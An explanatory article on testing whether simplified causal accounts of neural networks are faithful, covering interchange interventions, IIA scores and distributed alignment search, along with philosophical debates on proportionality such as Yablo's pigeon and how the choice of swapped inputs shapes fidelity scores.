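# How the choice of test inputs decides whether a simplified account of a neural network counts as faithful

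## How do researchers test whether a simple account of a neural network is faithful?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern the arithmetic. A researcher can print every quantity at every step, but it is hard to tell from the printout how the network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe this in terms a person can follow, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third".

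Researchers call a simple account of a neural network faithful when the network reaches its answers in the way the account describes, not by another route. To test this, they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. They usually measure fidelity, meaning how well the account matches the network under these interventions, as the share of correct predictions.

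### Networks and accounts as causal models

Causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, describes both the network and the simple description as causal models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism by holding the variable at a chosen value while the other mechanisms run as before.

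A neural network fits this definition. Its variables are the input numbers, the activation of each neuron and the output numbers, and a neuron's mechanism is typically a weighted sum of earlier activations followed by a simple non-linear function. Researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, whereas nobody can set at will the variables of other systems with huge numbers of interacting parts, such as the weather or an economy.

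A high-level account is a causal model that someone proposes as a description of what the network computes. It is much smaller than the network and has a few named variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard teaching example, in which a network receives three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and always returns their sum. The proposed account has a variable S1 equal to x + y, a variable w equal to z, and an output equal to S1 + w.

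Other accounts give the same output on all 1,000 inputs. The network might add y and z first, or keep the three numbers separate until the last step. Either way, it returns 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). Comparing outputs therefore can't distinguish between these accounts, which differ only in what they imply about the intermediate steps.

To test an account's intermediate variables, researchers need an alignment, which matches each variable of the account to a part of the network's internal state. For the sum S1, the alignment specifies the matching part, L1, and how to translate states of L1 into values of S1. The account ignores neurons that match no variable. For inputs and outputs, the translation is obvious from how people use the network. For the variables in between, Geiger and colleagues stipulate it. They count whatever state L1 takes on the input (4, 5, 6) as S1 = 9, because the account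 gives S1 that value there. If two inputs leave L1 in the same state but the account assigns them different sums, no consistent translation exists and the account is wrong under that alignment. L1 may still take somewhat different states on (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 0), since the account can lump them together as 9. Philosophers use the term proportionality when they discuss how much detail a good causal description should lump together.

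### One swap, step by step

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but with an internal state copied from its run on a source input. The following example tests S1 with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the account on the source and note that S1 = 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the account on the base, but hold S1 at 9. The variable w still equals 3, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.
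3. Run the network on the source and record the state at L1.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite L1 with the recorded state, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the network's output with 12.

An output of 12 is evidence that L1 carries the sum of the first two numbers and that the rest of the network uses it as that sum. If L1 carried only the first number, the network would return 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L1 carried the complete sum, the network would return 15, the source's own answer. If the output did not depend on L1, it would stay at 6.

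The theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to run, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out. An experimenter could write any numbers into L1. The reason to copy a state from a run on a source input is that its meaning is known, because the account determines what the state represents for that input.

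### Exact abstraction and its graded version

If the account is right, the swap should work for every pair of inputs. The theory states this ideal as constructive abstraction. In the notation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, slightly simplified, an account H is a constructive abstraction of a network N, under a given alignment, when

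$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every intervention that sets a part I of the network to a state i. The symbol τ stands for the alignment's translation from network states to account values. The left side intervenes in the network and then translates the result. The right side translates first and then intervenes in the account. Both routes must always arrive at the same place.

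The addition network has 1,000 possible inputs, which make 1,000,000 ordered pairs of base and source for S1 and another 1,000,000 for w. The number of combinations grows faster when a test swaps several variables at once, each from its own source. Geiger and colleagues study a small network that sees two pairs of shapes and must judge whether the pairs either both match or both fail to match. Three shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. They set the weights by hand so that the network follows the obvious three-step procedure, and the account passes every test.

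Networks that learn from data rarely do so well, and nobody can run every swap on a large one. Researchers therefore fall back on a proportion, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). For one variable X of the account, aligned with a location L, and a set D of pairs of base b and source s,

$$\mathrm{IIA}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\big)=H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\Big]$$

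The first term inside the brackets is the network's output on b, expressed in the account's terms, after L's state has been replaced with its state from s. The second is the output the account predicts. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ, so three matches in four swaps give a score of 0.75. Unlike the full definition of constructive abstraction, the formula compares only outputs.

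Papers define D differently. The formula in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) covers all ordered pairs of inputs, while Pîslar and colleagues average over a data set of pairs that they construct. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite set of pairs and counts a pair as a success only if the prediction holds for every variable in the account. The most general version, from Geiger and colleagues, replaces the set with an intervention distribution, which gives each possible swap a probability, and defines IIA as the expected share of correct predictions under that distribution. They deliberately leave the choice of distribution open, since someone with a safety concern may need a perfect match on certain inputs and care less about the rest.

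### Finding the alignment

Researchers don't know in advance where a network stores a quantity like S1, or whether it stores it at all, so they search for the alignment under which the account scores best. In the simplest method, whole-state patching, they copy the network's entire state at one layer and one word position, measure the IIA, and repeat this for other places. The number of candidates grows quickly because a variable could also be stored in any subset of the neurons at a place or spread over several places. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the set of possible alignments as "astronomically large".

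Individual neurons may also be the wrong units to swap. Geiger and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first neuron holds roughly 0.94p − 0.34q, the second holds 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher proposes that the first neuron stores p. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input where p is false and q is true, but replaces the first neuron's activation with its value from a source input where both are true. If the proposal were right, the output would change to "true". But the first neuron holds 0.60 on the source and the second holds 0.94 on the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is still "false". The test fails because each neuron stores a mixture of p and q. If the researcher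 treats the two activations as a point on a plane and rotates the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first of these coordinates and rotating the axes back gives the predicted "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the same paper's method, learns such a rotation. It rotates the base state and the source state, replaces a chosen number of the base state's coordinates with the source state's, rotates the result back and lets the network continue. The replaced coordinates span a subspace, a set of directions in the space of possible states. Training adjusts only the rotation, leaving the network and the account unchanged, so that the outputs after the swap match the account's predictions as closely as possible. On a network that had learned the two-pairs task, with random vectors in place of shapes, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment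 in a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

DAS is trained on pairs of base and source inputs, each labelled with the output that the account predicts. The experimenter picks these pairs before any score exists. DAS returns the subspace for which the account scores highest on those pairs, and the main results that Geiger and colleagues report are accuracies on the same training pairs. They also ran the search on networks with random weights, which solve the task only at chance level. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They take the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct wholly new behaviour out of random structure. It also means that part of a high score in a very wide layer may come from the search.

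### Reading the score

An IIA of 100% means that the network did what the account predicted on every swap in the test. If the test covered every possible swap, the account has passed everything that interchange interventions can check under that alignment, but it may still be uninformative. Pîslar and colleagues ran the addition experiment on a real 12-layer language model, GPT-2 small, after training it further until it summed three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. One of their accounts has a single inner variable, equal to the whole sum, which the output repeats. It scored 100% at every layer. This account must score 100% whenever the swapped subspace carries everything the output depends on, because the swap then transplants the source's answer. The more informative accounts scored lower. Accounts that keep one of the numbers separate fitted well up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the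 complete-sum account still did. In between, "sum of the first two" beat the other two ways of pairing the numbers, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, but it was only partly accurate.

Partial accuracy is hard to interpret because an average does not show which swaps failed. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula of the form "A and B, or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between words of the input, each true half the time. The model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. DAS then found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, they found two groups, one with "A and B" true and one with it false. Swaps within a group nearly always worked and swaps between groups often failed, as expected if the place carries only C. A noisy copy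 of the answer would instead fail occasionally on any kind of input. If the place carries only C, a swap fails when the two inputs differ on "A and B" and C is false in the source. "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, so two random inputs differ on it three times in eight, and C is false in the source half the time. The expected score is therefore 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured 0.78.

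In 2021, Geiger and colleagues dealt with partial success by reporting the set of inputs on which their account held, instead of an average. They tested BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and which got 88% of a hard test set right. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network got right and ran all 1,000,000 ordered swaps for each variable and location. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, had the predicted result. For almost every variable in their account, that group was a sizeable part of the sample, and they claimed the account only for inputs of that kind.

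A plain IIA score also depends on the set of swaps used to compute it. Geiger and colleagues note that if base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy, and the addition network would score 100% under every account that adds correctly. Richer sets of swaps test an account more strictly, so researchers have to decide how rich the set should be before they can interpret the score. They must also decide what a high score on that set allows them to conclude about the network.

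## When is a cause described at the right level of detail?

High-level accounts leave out detail on purpose, as S1 does when it lumps several network states together as 9. A high IIA shows that, despite this lumping, the account predicts the network's behavior well on the swaps tested. It doesn't show that the account describes the cause at the right level of detail, which philosophers call proportionality. A description of a cause is proportional when it includes all the detail that matters to the effect and no more. The philosophers' examples involve pigeons and picture hooks, but they also have a coarse variable that lumps many detailed states together and looks better or worse depending on which cases are chosen.

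Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in a 1992 paper on mental causation. A person's brain state seems to be enough to produce their behaviour, so it is unclear what a belief or a pain could add. As Christopher Hitchcock explains in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Yablo used proportionality to argue that a mental cause sometimes excludes the physical one, because the physical description is too specific for the effect.

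### Yablo's pigeon

Sophie the pigeon pecks at red things and only at red things. When she pecks at a scarlet target, does she peck because it is red or because it is scarlet? The target is both, since anything scarlet is also red. Yablo answered that "red" describes the cause at the right level of detail and "scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target too.

He made this precise with a few definitions. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) adapts them as follows. Let C be a property, such as being red, and C\* a more specific version of it, such as being scarlet.

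- C screens off C\* from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had C been present without C\*.
- C is enough for the effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
- The effect requires C if no more general property screens C off.
- C is proportional to the effect if it is enough for the effect and the effect requires it.

Red meets both conditions. It is enough for pecking because Sophie would also have pecked at a red target of any other shade. Pecking also requires it, because anything more general is not enough. "Brightly coloured", for example, includes green, which Sophie ignores. Scarlet is enough, but pecking doesn't require it, since red screens it off.

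According to *Proportionality* (2021), a blog post by the philosopher James Woodward, Yablo held that the claim about scarlet is false in this case. But as a test of truth, proportionality would rule out many causal claims that people ordinarily accept. Socrates drank hemlock and died, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves, so "drinking hemlock" is more specific than his death required. Hardly anyone would conclude that drinking hemlock didn't cause his death. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raise a similar objection in *Against proportionality* (2012). Suppose Y depends on X, and Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. X = 3 wasn't necessary for Y = 6, yet it would be odd to deny that X = 3 caused it. Woodward agrees, and treats true causal claims as more or less proportional. The *Erkenntnis* article also treats proportionality as a virtue that can conflict with others.

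### Woodward's condition and its revision

According to Woodward's interventionist theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes X and affects Y only through X. Causes and effects are variables with at least two values, as in the causal models researchers use to describe networks. "The scarlet colour caused the pecking" is therefore incomplete until we specify the alternative to scarlet.

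In 2010 Woodward proposed a condition for proportional causes, quoted in full in Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). Ideally, a causal claim gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect takes each of its possible states and "conveys only such information". No two values of the cause variable should lead to the same state of the effect.

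If the alternative to scarlet is non-scarlet, the claim implies that Sophie would not have pecked at a crimson target, which is inaccurate. If the cause variable instead has a separate value for every shade, together with a list of the shades that make her peck, the description is accurate, but it separates scarlet from crimson even though the difference doesn't affect whether she pecks. Using red and non-red as the two values avoids both faults.

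Shapiro and Sober's curve is also a problem for this condition. X = 3 and X = 22 have the same effect, so the condition counts against a causal claim merely because the curve bends. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) accepts the point and drops the demand for a one-to-one match. Under his revised condition, the better of two causal claims about the same effect is, other things being equal, the one that more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes. A claim can be at fault for implying a dependence that doesn't exist, which he calls falsity, or for leaving out one that does, which he calls omission. In the 2021 post he describes omission as the distinctive concern of proportionality. For example, citing scarlet as the cause omits the fact that Sophie also pecks at other reds.

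Without the requirement of a one-to-one match, a very detailed cause can be as proportional as a coarse one. Hitchcock gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that holds up to 20 pounds. One can explain the fall by saying that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, or by giving its exact weight and adding the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. Both explanations contain the same information about how falling depends on weight. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because the same variable can also be used to work out the shipping cost, whether a person can lift the picture, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it, whereas a variable that records only whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds is useful for just one effect.

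Woodward replied that he agreed with most of this and that proportionality still permits people to leave out detail. Once the temperature and volume of a dilute gas are fixed, the positions and speeds of its individual molecules make almost no further difference to its pressure, so an explanation of the pressure may omit them, although it need not. He also accepted that the right level of detail depends on the effects under study, and that a model with several effects may need a more detailed description of the cause than any one of them would.

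Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, isn't fully convinced that the curve example justifies dropping the one-to-one demand, and would still rank red versus non-red above the shade-by-shade variable. The dispute matters because the revised condition can show only that a coarse description is no worse than a complete and detailed one, not that it is better.

### Grouping states by their effects

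The *Erkenntnis* article gives a formal version of proportionality that does favour coarse variables. It draws on causal feature learning, which Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues proposed in 2014 for computer vision. They wanted to use an image's pixel values to find the visual feature that causes a behaviour, such as the red traffic light that makes a self-driving car stop.

The method starts with a space of detailed states. For each state x, it assumes a definite probability distribution over the effect Y when someone intervenes to produce x, written p(Y | do(x)). It then puts two states in the same group exactly when they have the same effect:

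$$x_1\sim x_2\iff p(Y=y\mid do(x_1))=p(Y=y\mid do(x_2))\ \text{ for every value } y \text{ of } Y$$

Each group is one value of the coarse variable. In Sophie's case the detailed states are hues, from 0 to 360 degrees on the colour wheel. She pecks with probability 1 when shown any red hue and with probability 0 when shown any other hue, so the method returns two groups, red and non-red.

A value c of a coarse variable C usually has many realizers, the detailed states that count as c. The effect of setting C to c is therefore a set of distributions, one for each realizer:

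$$p(Y\mid do(C=c))=\{\,p(Y\mid do(x)) : x\in c\,\}$$

The effect is determinate if this set has a single member, meaning every realizer gives the same result. Red has a determinate effect on pecking, but non-scarlet doesn't, because crimson and cyan are both non-scarlet, and crimson makes Sophie peck while cyan doesn't. In this framework, having a determinate effect is the same as being "enough for" the effect in Yablo's sense, extended to effects that occur with some probability.

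On this account, a variable is proportional if each of its values has a determinate effect and no coarser variable has that property. The first condition keeps the variable from being too coarse, and the second excludes detail that makes no difference to the effect.

A finer variable also has determinate effects, so the preference for a coarser one needs a justification. The *Erkenntnis* article bases its justification on a short theorem. X is a determinate cause of Y if X has determinate effects on Y and at least two of its values have different effects. A refinement of X is a variable whose values each fall within some value of X, with at least one in each. It need not cover every case that X covers, so scarlet/cyan is a refinement of red/non-red. Theorem 1 is that every refinement of a determinate cause of Y is also a determinate cause of Y.

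All realizers of a given value of the refinement also realize a single value of X. Realizers of the same value of X all have the same effect, so the refinement's effects are determinate. If two values of X have different effects, the refinement has a value within each of them, and those values also have different effects. So the refinement makes a difference to Y too.

The converse is false. Scarlet/cyan is a determinate cause of pecking, but it refines "warm colour/cool colour", which is not a determinate cause because amber is warm and Sophie ignores it. A true claim about a coarse variable therefore implies the matching claims about all its refinements, but a true claim about a refinement doesn't settle which coarser claims hold. For example, if red/non-red is a determinate cause of pecking, then so are scarlet/cyan and crimson/amber, but neither of these implies the claim about red/non-red.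 In this sense the coarser claim is more informative, and the proportional variable gives the most informative true claim of its kind.

The phrase "of its kind" limits the theorem to bare claims that one variable is a determinate cause of another. If a detailed claim comes with a full list of which shades produce pecking, as in Hitchcock's format, it implies everything that the claim about red implies. According to the article, the result depends on the form of the causal statement, and a detailed explanation may contain useful information about mechanisms. Even so, the theorem shows that a coarse claim has to hold for every realizer, including those that nobody has tried.

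### Scarlet versus cyan

Franklin-Hall noticed that the argument for red relies on comparing it with a weak alternative. She replaces scarlet/non-scarlet with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and changing it back starts the pecking again. The variable gives accurate information about both outcomes and has no surplus values, so it satisfies Woodward's 2010 condition as well as red/non-red does.

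The trick works for almost any event. To explain why a car travelling at 50 miles per hour crashed on a bend, one can cite a variable with the values "over 30" and "not over 30", or one with the values "exactly 50" and "exactly 20". As long as the car would have stayed on the road at 20, the values of each variable match crashing and not crashing one to one. In general, one builds a variable from the detailed state that occurred and another detailed state that would not have produced the effect, and ignores all other states. The condition then gives no reason to prefer the coarse description, because the only cases that would distinguish it from the detailed one have been left out.

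An obvious repair is to require that the values of the cause cover all the relevant possibilities. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity and argues that it goes too far. Suppose Sophie also pecks if someone offers her food, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum with an electric current. Then the variable "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" versus "none of these" covers more possibilities than red/non-red, so it ranks higher under the repaired condition. Scientists don't explain events this way. Ecologists who find few rabbits in a valley may cite a boom in foxes, but not a single factor that consists of foxes or flood or hunters or influenza or an earthquake. Such a description is so general that it gives hardly any information about what happened, a problem she calls "explanatory hypoxia". Franklin-Hall traces both problems to how little the theory restricts the choice of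 variables. Anything with two values may count as a cause, so there is always a variable that meets the condition but offends common sense.

Woodward's revised condition handles scarlet/cyan by comparing it with another variable. The claim about scarlet and cyan is true, but it omits what Sophie does with crimson, olive and every other colour, which the other variable represents. Woodward argues that the long list combines separate causes. An experimenter can vary the colour of the target while leaving the pigeon's chin alone, and a blindfold would block the effect of colour but not the effect of tickling. A model can represent these possibilities if it has separate variables for colour, food and tickling, but not if it combines them into one.

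Blanchard reaches the same ranking by asking which explanation contains the other. Any intervention that turns the target cyan also turns it non-red, so the red/non-red explanation already implies that turning the target cyan would have prevented the pecking. It also implies that any other non-red colour would have prevented it and that crimson wouldn't, so it contains everything in the scarlet/cyan explanation and more. The long list doesn't contain the red explanation in this way. The red explanation implies that changing only the colour would have prevented the pecking. The list doesn't imply this, because it leaves open that a tickle caused the pecking, in which case changing the colour would have achieved nothing. Since the list and the red explanation each contain something the other lacks, one can prefer red to scarlet without having to prefer the list to red.

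The shortest reply, in the *Erkenntnis* article, is that scarlet/cyan refines red/non-red, which has determinate effects. Scarlet/cyan therefore isn't the coarsest variable with determinate effects, so it isn't proportional.

These replies all depend on knowing how Sophie responds to colours other than scarlet and cyan. McDonald makes this dependence explicit in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*. She argues that a variable is a fair candidate only if its values are exhaustive and exclusive, meaning that the thing in question has exactly one of them in every possibility under consideration. Whether the values are exhaustive therefore depends on which possibilities are considered. In most settings a paint chip could be any colour, so a scarlet/cyan variable isn't exhaustive; a beige chip, for example, has neither value. If the causal claim is only about chips from a local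 factory that makes just scarlet and cyan, the variable is exhaustive. The sentence "if the chip hadn't been scarlet, Sophie wouldn't have pecked" is then true, though it is false when all colours are considered.

McDonald uses this relativity to defend the strong view that causes must be proportional. Drinking hemlock is a proportional cause of Socrates' death if the only alternative considered is that he drinks no hemlock and lives, and she thinks listeners understand the ordinary claim that drinking hemlock caused his death this way. Other philosophers object that people agree about such examples even when nobody has specified the alternatives, which suggests that their judgments don't depend on the alternatives. McDonald answers that listeners supply the missing alternatives as they do in conversation, by assuming that a speaker has mentioned what is relevant and no more.

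Whatever one thinks of hemlock, the conclusion from the factory example doesn't depend on how people talk. McDonald presents scarlet/cyan and red/non-red as variables that never compete, because only one of them can be exhaustive for a given range. But by her own definition, red/non-red is also exhaustive at the factory, since every chip there is one or the other. The two variables sort the factory's chips identically, and so does warm/cool. An experimenter who has only those chips can't find out, however many times she intervenes, whether Sophie responds to scarlet, to red or to warm colours in general.

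Causal feature learning also depends on the choice of cases, through its space of detailed states. If the space contains only scarlet and cyan, the method returns two groups that fit all of these descriptions equally well. If the space includes food and tickling as well as colours, every state that makes Sophie peck falls into the same group, which is Franklin-Hall's long list again. When an effect has two outcomes and no element of chance, the coarsest variable with determinate effects always has two values, "whatever produces the effect" and "whatever doesn't". The definition finds the right level of detail only after someone has chosen a sensible range of cases.

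### Counting how often each case occurs

The criteria so far depend on which cases are possible and ignore how common they are. A measure of proportionality by Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, depends on both. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a certainty has none. For a cause X and an effect Y, the normalized variation of information is

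$$\mathrm{NVI}(Y;\hat X)=\frac{H(Y\mid \hat X)+H(\hat X\mid Y)}{H(Y,\hat X)}$$

The hat means that the probabilities describe an intervention on X. H(Y | X̂) is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains once the cause is known, and it is large if the cause variable is too coarse to determine the effect. H(X̂ | Y) is the average uncertainty about the cause that remains once the effect is known, and it is large if the cause variable makes distinctions that don't matter. The two terms correspond to the two halves of Woodward's 2010 condition. Dividing by the joint entropy of cause and effect keeps the result between 0 and 1, where 0 is a perfect one-to-one match.

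Gebharter and Eronen work through an abstract example with four equally likely fine states, two of which produce one outcome and two the other. In Sophie's case, the states could be scarlet, crimson, amber and cyan. The coarse cause, red/non-red, matches pecking exactly and scores 0. The fine cause, the exact shade, also determines whether she pecks, so H(Y | X̂) is 0. But knowing whether she pecked still leaves two equally likely shades (scarlet or crimson if she did, amber or cyan if she didn't), which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Dividing that by the joint entropy of 2 bits gives a score of 0.5.

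Gebharter and Eronen also try a coarse variable that draws the line in the wrong place, with three fine states on one side and one on the other. A variable of this kind, such as warm/cool, which groups amber with the reds, scores 0.79, worse than the exact shade. If the effect has four outcomes, one for each fine state, the fine variable does better than the correct coarse one, scoring 0 against 0.5. They conclude that whether the coarse or the fine cause is more proportional depends on the facts of the system and can't be established by philosophical argument alone.

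It also depends on how often each value of the cause occurs before any intervention. They weight the values by these frequencies, and note that other weightings are possible. The top row of the table below gives the scores for their equal weights. The other rows apply their formula to the same pigeon and four colours, with different frequencies.

| Share of scarlet, crimson, amber, cyan | Red/non-red | Exact shade | Warm/cool |
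|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 45%, 5%, 45%, 5% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25%, 25%, 5%, 45% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 25%, 25%, 0%, 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

When scarlet and amber dominate, the score of the exact shade improves from 0.50 to about 0.32, because 0.47 of its 1.47 bits of entropy are irrelevant to pecking. When crimson and cyan never occur, only one shade leads to each outcome. The exact shade then matches pecking one to one and scores 0, so the coarse variable no longer has any advantage. Sophie herself has not changed, and she would still peck at crimson if she saw it.

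The warm/cool column shows the opposite danger, that a variable can be too coarse and still look right. Its score improves from 0.79 to 0.39 as amber becomes rare and reaches a perfect 0 when amber disappears. At that point no score can distinguish warm/cool from red/non-red. Unlike the entropy score, the requirement of determinate effects depends only on the distribution's support, the set of cases with more than zero probability. Warm/cool fails this requirement as long as amber has any chance of occurring and passes once it has none. So a rare case can barely affect an average and still decide whether all realizers of a value have the same effect.

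Which of these behaviours is preferable depends on the purpose. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo note that proportionality, as Woodward applies it, works against lossy compression, which gives up some information about the effect for a simpler description. The requirement of determinate effects is just as strict, and in a messy system it may rule out nearly every coarse variable. Gebharter and Eronen give the example of a mental state that leads to another with probability 0.7 when one brain state realizes it and 0.69 when another does. They expect such small differences to be common in the brain, and their own measure allows for them. In one case they construct, the realizers differ but the coarse cause still scores slightly better than the fine one, at 0.977 against 0.983 (lower is better). Both scores are close to the worst possible, so the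 coarse cause's advantage means little.

Gebharter and Eronen's conclusion is less favorable to high-level causes than defenders of those causes would like. In their model, knowing the fine cause always leaves at most as much uncertainty about the effect as knowing the coarse cause that depends on it. The coarse cause gives no additional control over the outcome, however well it scores on proportionality. A good score means that the coarse variable contains little surplus detail, not that it has any influence beyond that of its realizers.

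### Setting a coarse variable

An experimenter who makes a target red must make it a particular shade of red. Similarly, every intervention on a coarse variable also sets a more specific state that realizes it, and the result may depend on which one. The *Erkenntnis* article calls such interventions ambiguous, following 2004 work by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines.

Shapiro and Sober (2007) argued that if a coarse variable makes a difference to an effect, then some of the detailed states beneath it must too, but that the reverse doesn't hold. In their example, setting the coarse variable to a value means drawing one of the detailed states that realize that value, according to a particular probability distribution. The detailed states can then affect the outcome while the coarse variable has no effect, because the differences average out.

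Suppose that targets come in light red, light green, dark red and dark green, and that Sophie pecks only at the reds. An experimenter tests whether lightness matters. If she draws red and green equally often for both the light and the dark targets, Sophie pecks at half of each, and lightness appears to make no difference. If she instead draws nine light reds for every light green and leaves the dark targets as they were, Sophie pecks at 90% of the light targets and 50% of the dark ones, so lightness appears to matter a great deal. Each result is correct for the mix of targets that produced it.

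The *Erkenntnis* article replies that the averaging argument shows less than Shapiro and Sober thought. It shows that setting the coarse variable makes no difference under some mixes of realizers but does under others, so "the effect of making the target light" doesn't refer to one thing. The article therefore recommends reading causal claims about coarse variables as requiring determinate effects. On this reading, red/non-red is a determinate cause of pecking under every mix, and lightness isn't one under any. The converse of Theorem 1 still fails, but now because a coarse variable can lack determinate effects when its refinement has them. If both have determinate effects and the refinement makes a difference, the coarse variable does too.

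The requirement would rule out causal claims that people often make about variables whose effects aren't fully determinate. Woodward considers two versions of the interventionist definition. In the permissive version, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X from one value to another changes Y. In the strict version, all interventions that make the same change to X must change Y in the same way. The claim that scarlet rather than non-scarlet caused the pecking is true under the permissive version and false under the strict one. Woodward mostly uses the permissive version because the strict one rejects many claims that people accept, though he thinks neither is more correct. The *Erkenntnis* article doesn't require determinacy either. It allows a theory in which an ambiguous intervention has a range of probabilities as its effect.

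A researcher can also keep the average and state the distribution of realizers that produced it. The result is then a well-defined fact about that distribution, such as "Sophie pecks at 90% of light targets when nine in ten of them are red". It supports predictions about a different mix only if all the realizers have the same effect. Researchers who use interchange interventions to test a high-level account of a network choose such a distribution whenever they choose source inputs, because each source input supplies one realizer of the value they want to set.

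## Why does the fidelity score depend on which inputs are swapped?

The source input supplies the realizer, and the base input supplies the rest of the network's state, where the realizer takes effect. A test averages the results of this swap over many pairs of inputs, so the score depends on which pairs the researcher draws and how often.

### The score as an expected value

Let a(b, s, X) equal 1 if the network's output matches the account's prediction when the variable X takes its value from source s in a run on base b, and 0 if it doesn't. An intervention distribution P gives every such combination a probability, and

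$$\mathrm{IIA}_P=\mathbb{E}_{(b,s,X)\sim P}\big[a(b,s,X)\big]=\sum_{b,s,X}P(b,s,X)\,a(b,s,X)$$

The earlier formula, which averages over a set D of pairs, is the special case where the test swaps a single variable and every pair in D is equally likely.

The choice of which variable to swap can change the score by itself. Suppose an account of the addition network predicts every swap of w correctly but only 60% of the swaps of S1. A test that swaps each of them half the time gives 0.80, and a test that swaps w nine times out of ten gives 0.96. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) considers tests that swap each variable of an account with probability p. In Asiaee's view, changing p changes the claim being tested, because p = 0.1 tests fidelity under mild changes and p = 0.5 tests it under severe ones.

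*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) separates the circumstances of an intervention from how it is carried out. It uses "intervention distribution" in a narrow sense, for the probability of each detailed intervention given the high-level one. Its example is setting a room to 70°F. Many arrangements of the air have that average temperature, including one in which a corner is superheated and everything else is frozen. If the heater has a fan, an even spread is far more likely, so the paper weights each arrangement by its probability. In a test of a network, the base input corresponds to the circumstances, and the source inputs determine the detailed interventions. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the mix of sources determines how often the test sets S1 to 9 with the state from 4 + 5 and how often with the state from 0 + 9.

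### Which cases occur and how often

Each term in the sum is a probability multiplied by 0 or 1, so the sum reaches 1 only if a = 1 for every combination with nonzero probability. Changing the probabilities therefore can't lower a perfect score unless it gives a positive probability to a combination that had none.

An intermediate score also depends on the weight given to each swap. If the swaps include at least one success and one failure, reweighting the same swaps can produce any score strictly between 0 and 1, so the score reflects the weighting as much as the network.

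The score depends on which inputs are swapped because it is an average. Geiger and colleagues (2025) define approximate abstraction so that any summary statistic can be used, and IIA uses the mean. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern also define a stricter measure, the largest error over all allowed interventions and circumstances. If the only possible errors are 0 and 1, that measure is 0 exactly when IIA is 1 on a distribution that covers all those cases. The stricter measure doesn't depend on how the cases are weighted, but a single failure in a million gives it the worst possible value. Beckers and colleagues also defend averaging, arguing that people often adopt an abstraction to leave out rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium.

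A perfect score on a sample of swaps is weaker evidence than a perfect expected score. If a failing case has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random swaps misses it about 90% of the time. Even a test of every pair of inputs only writes states into the network that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the term interchange abstraction for passing the test on every pair, and shows that this amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to those states.

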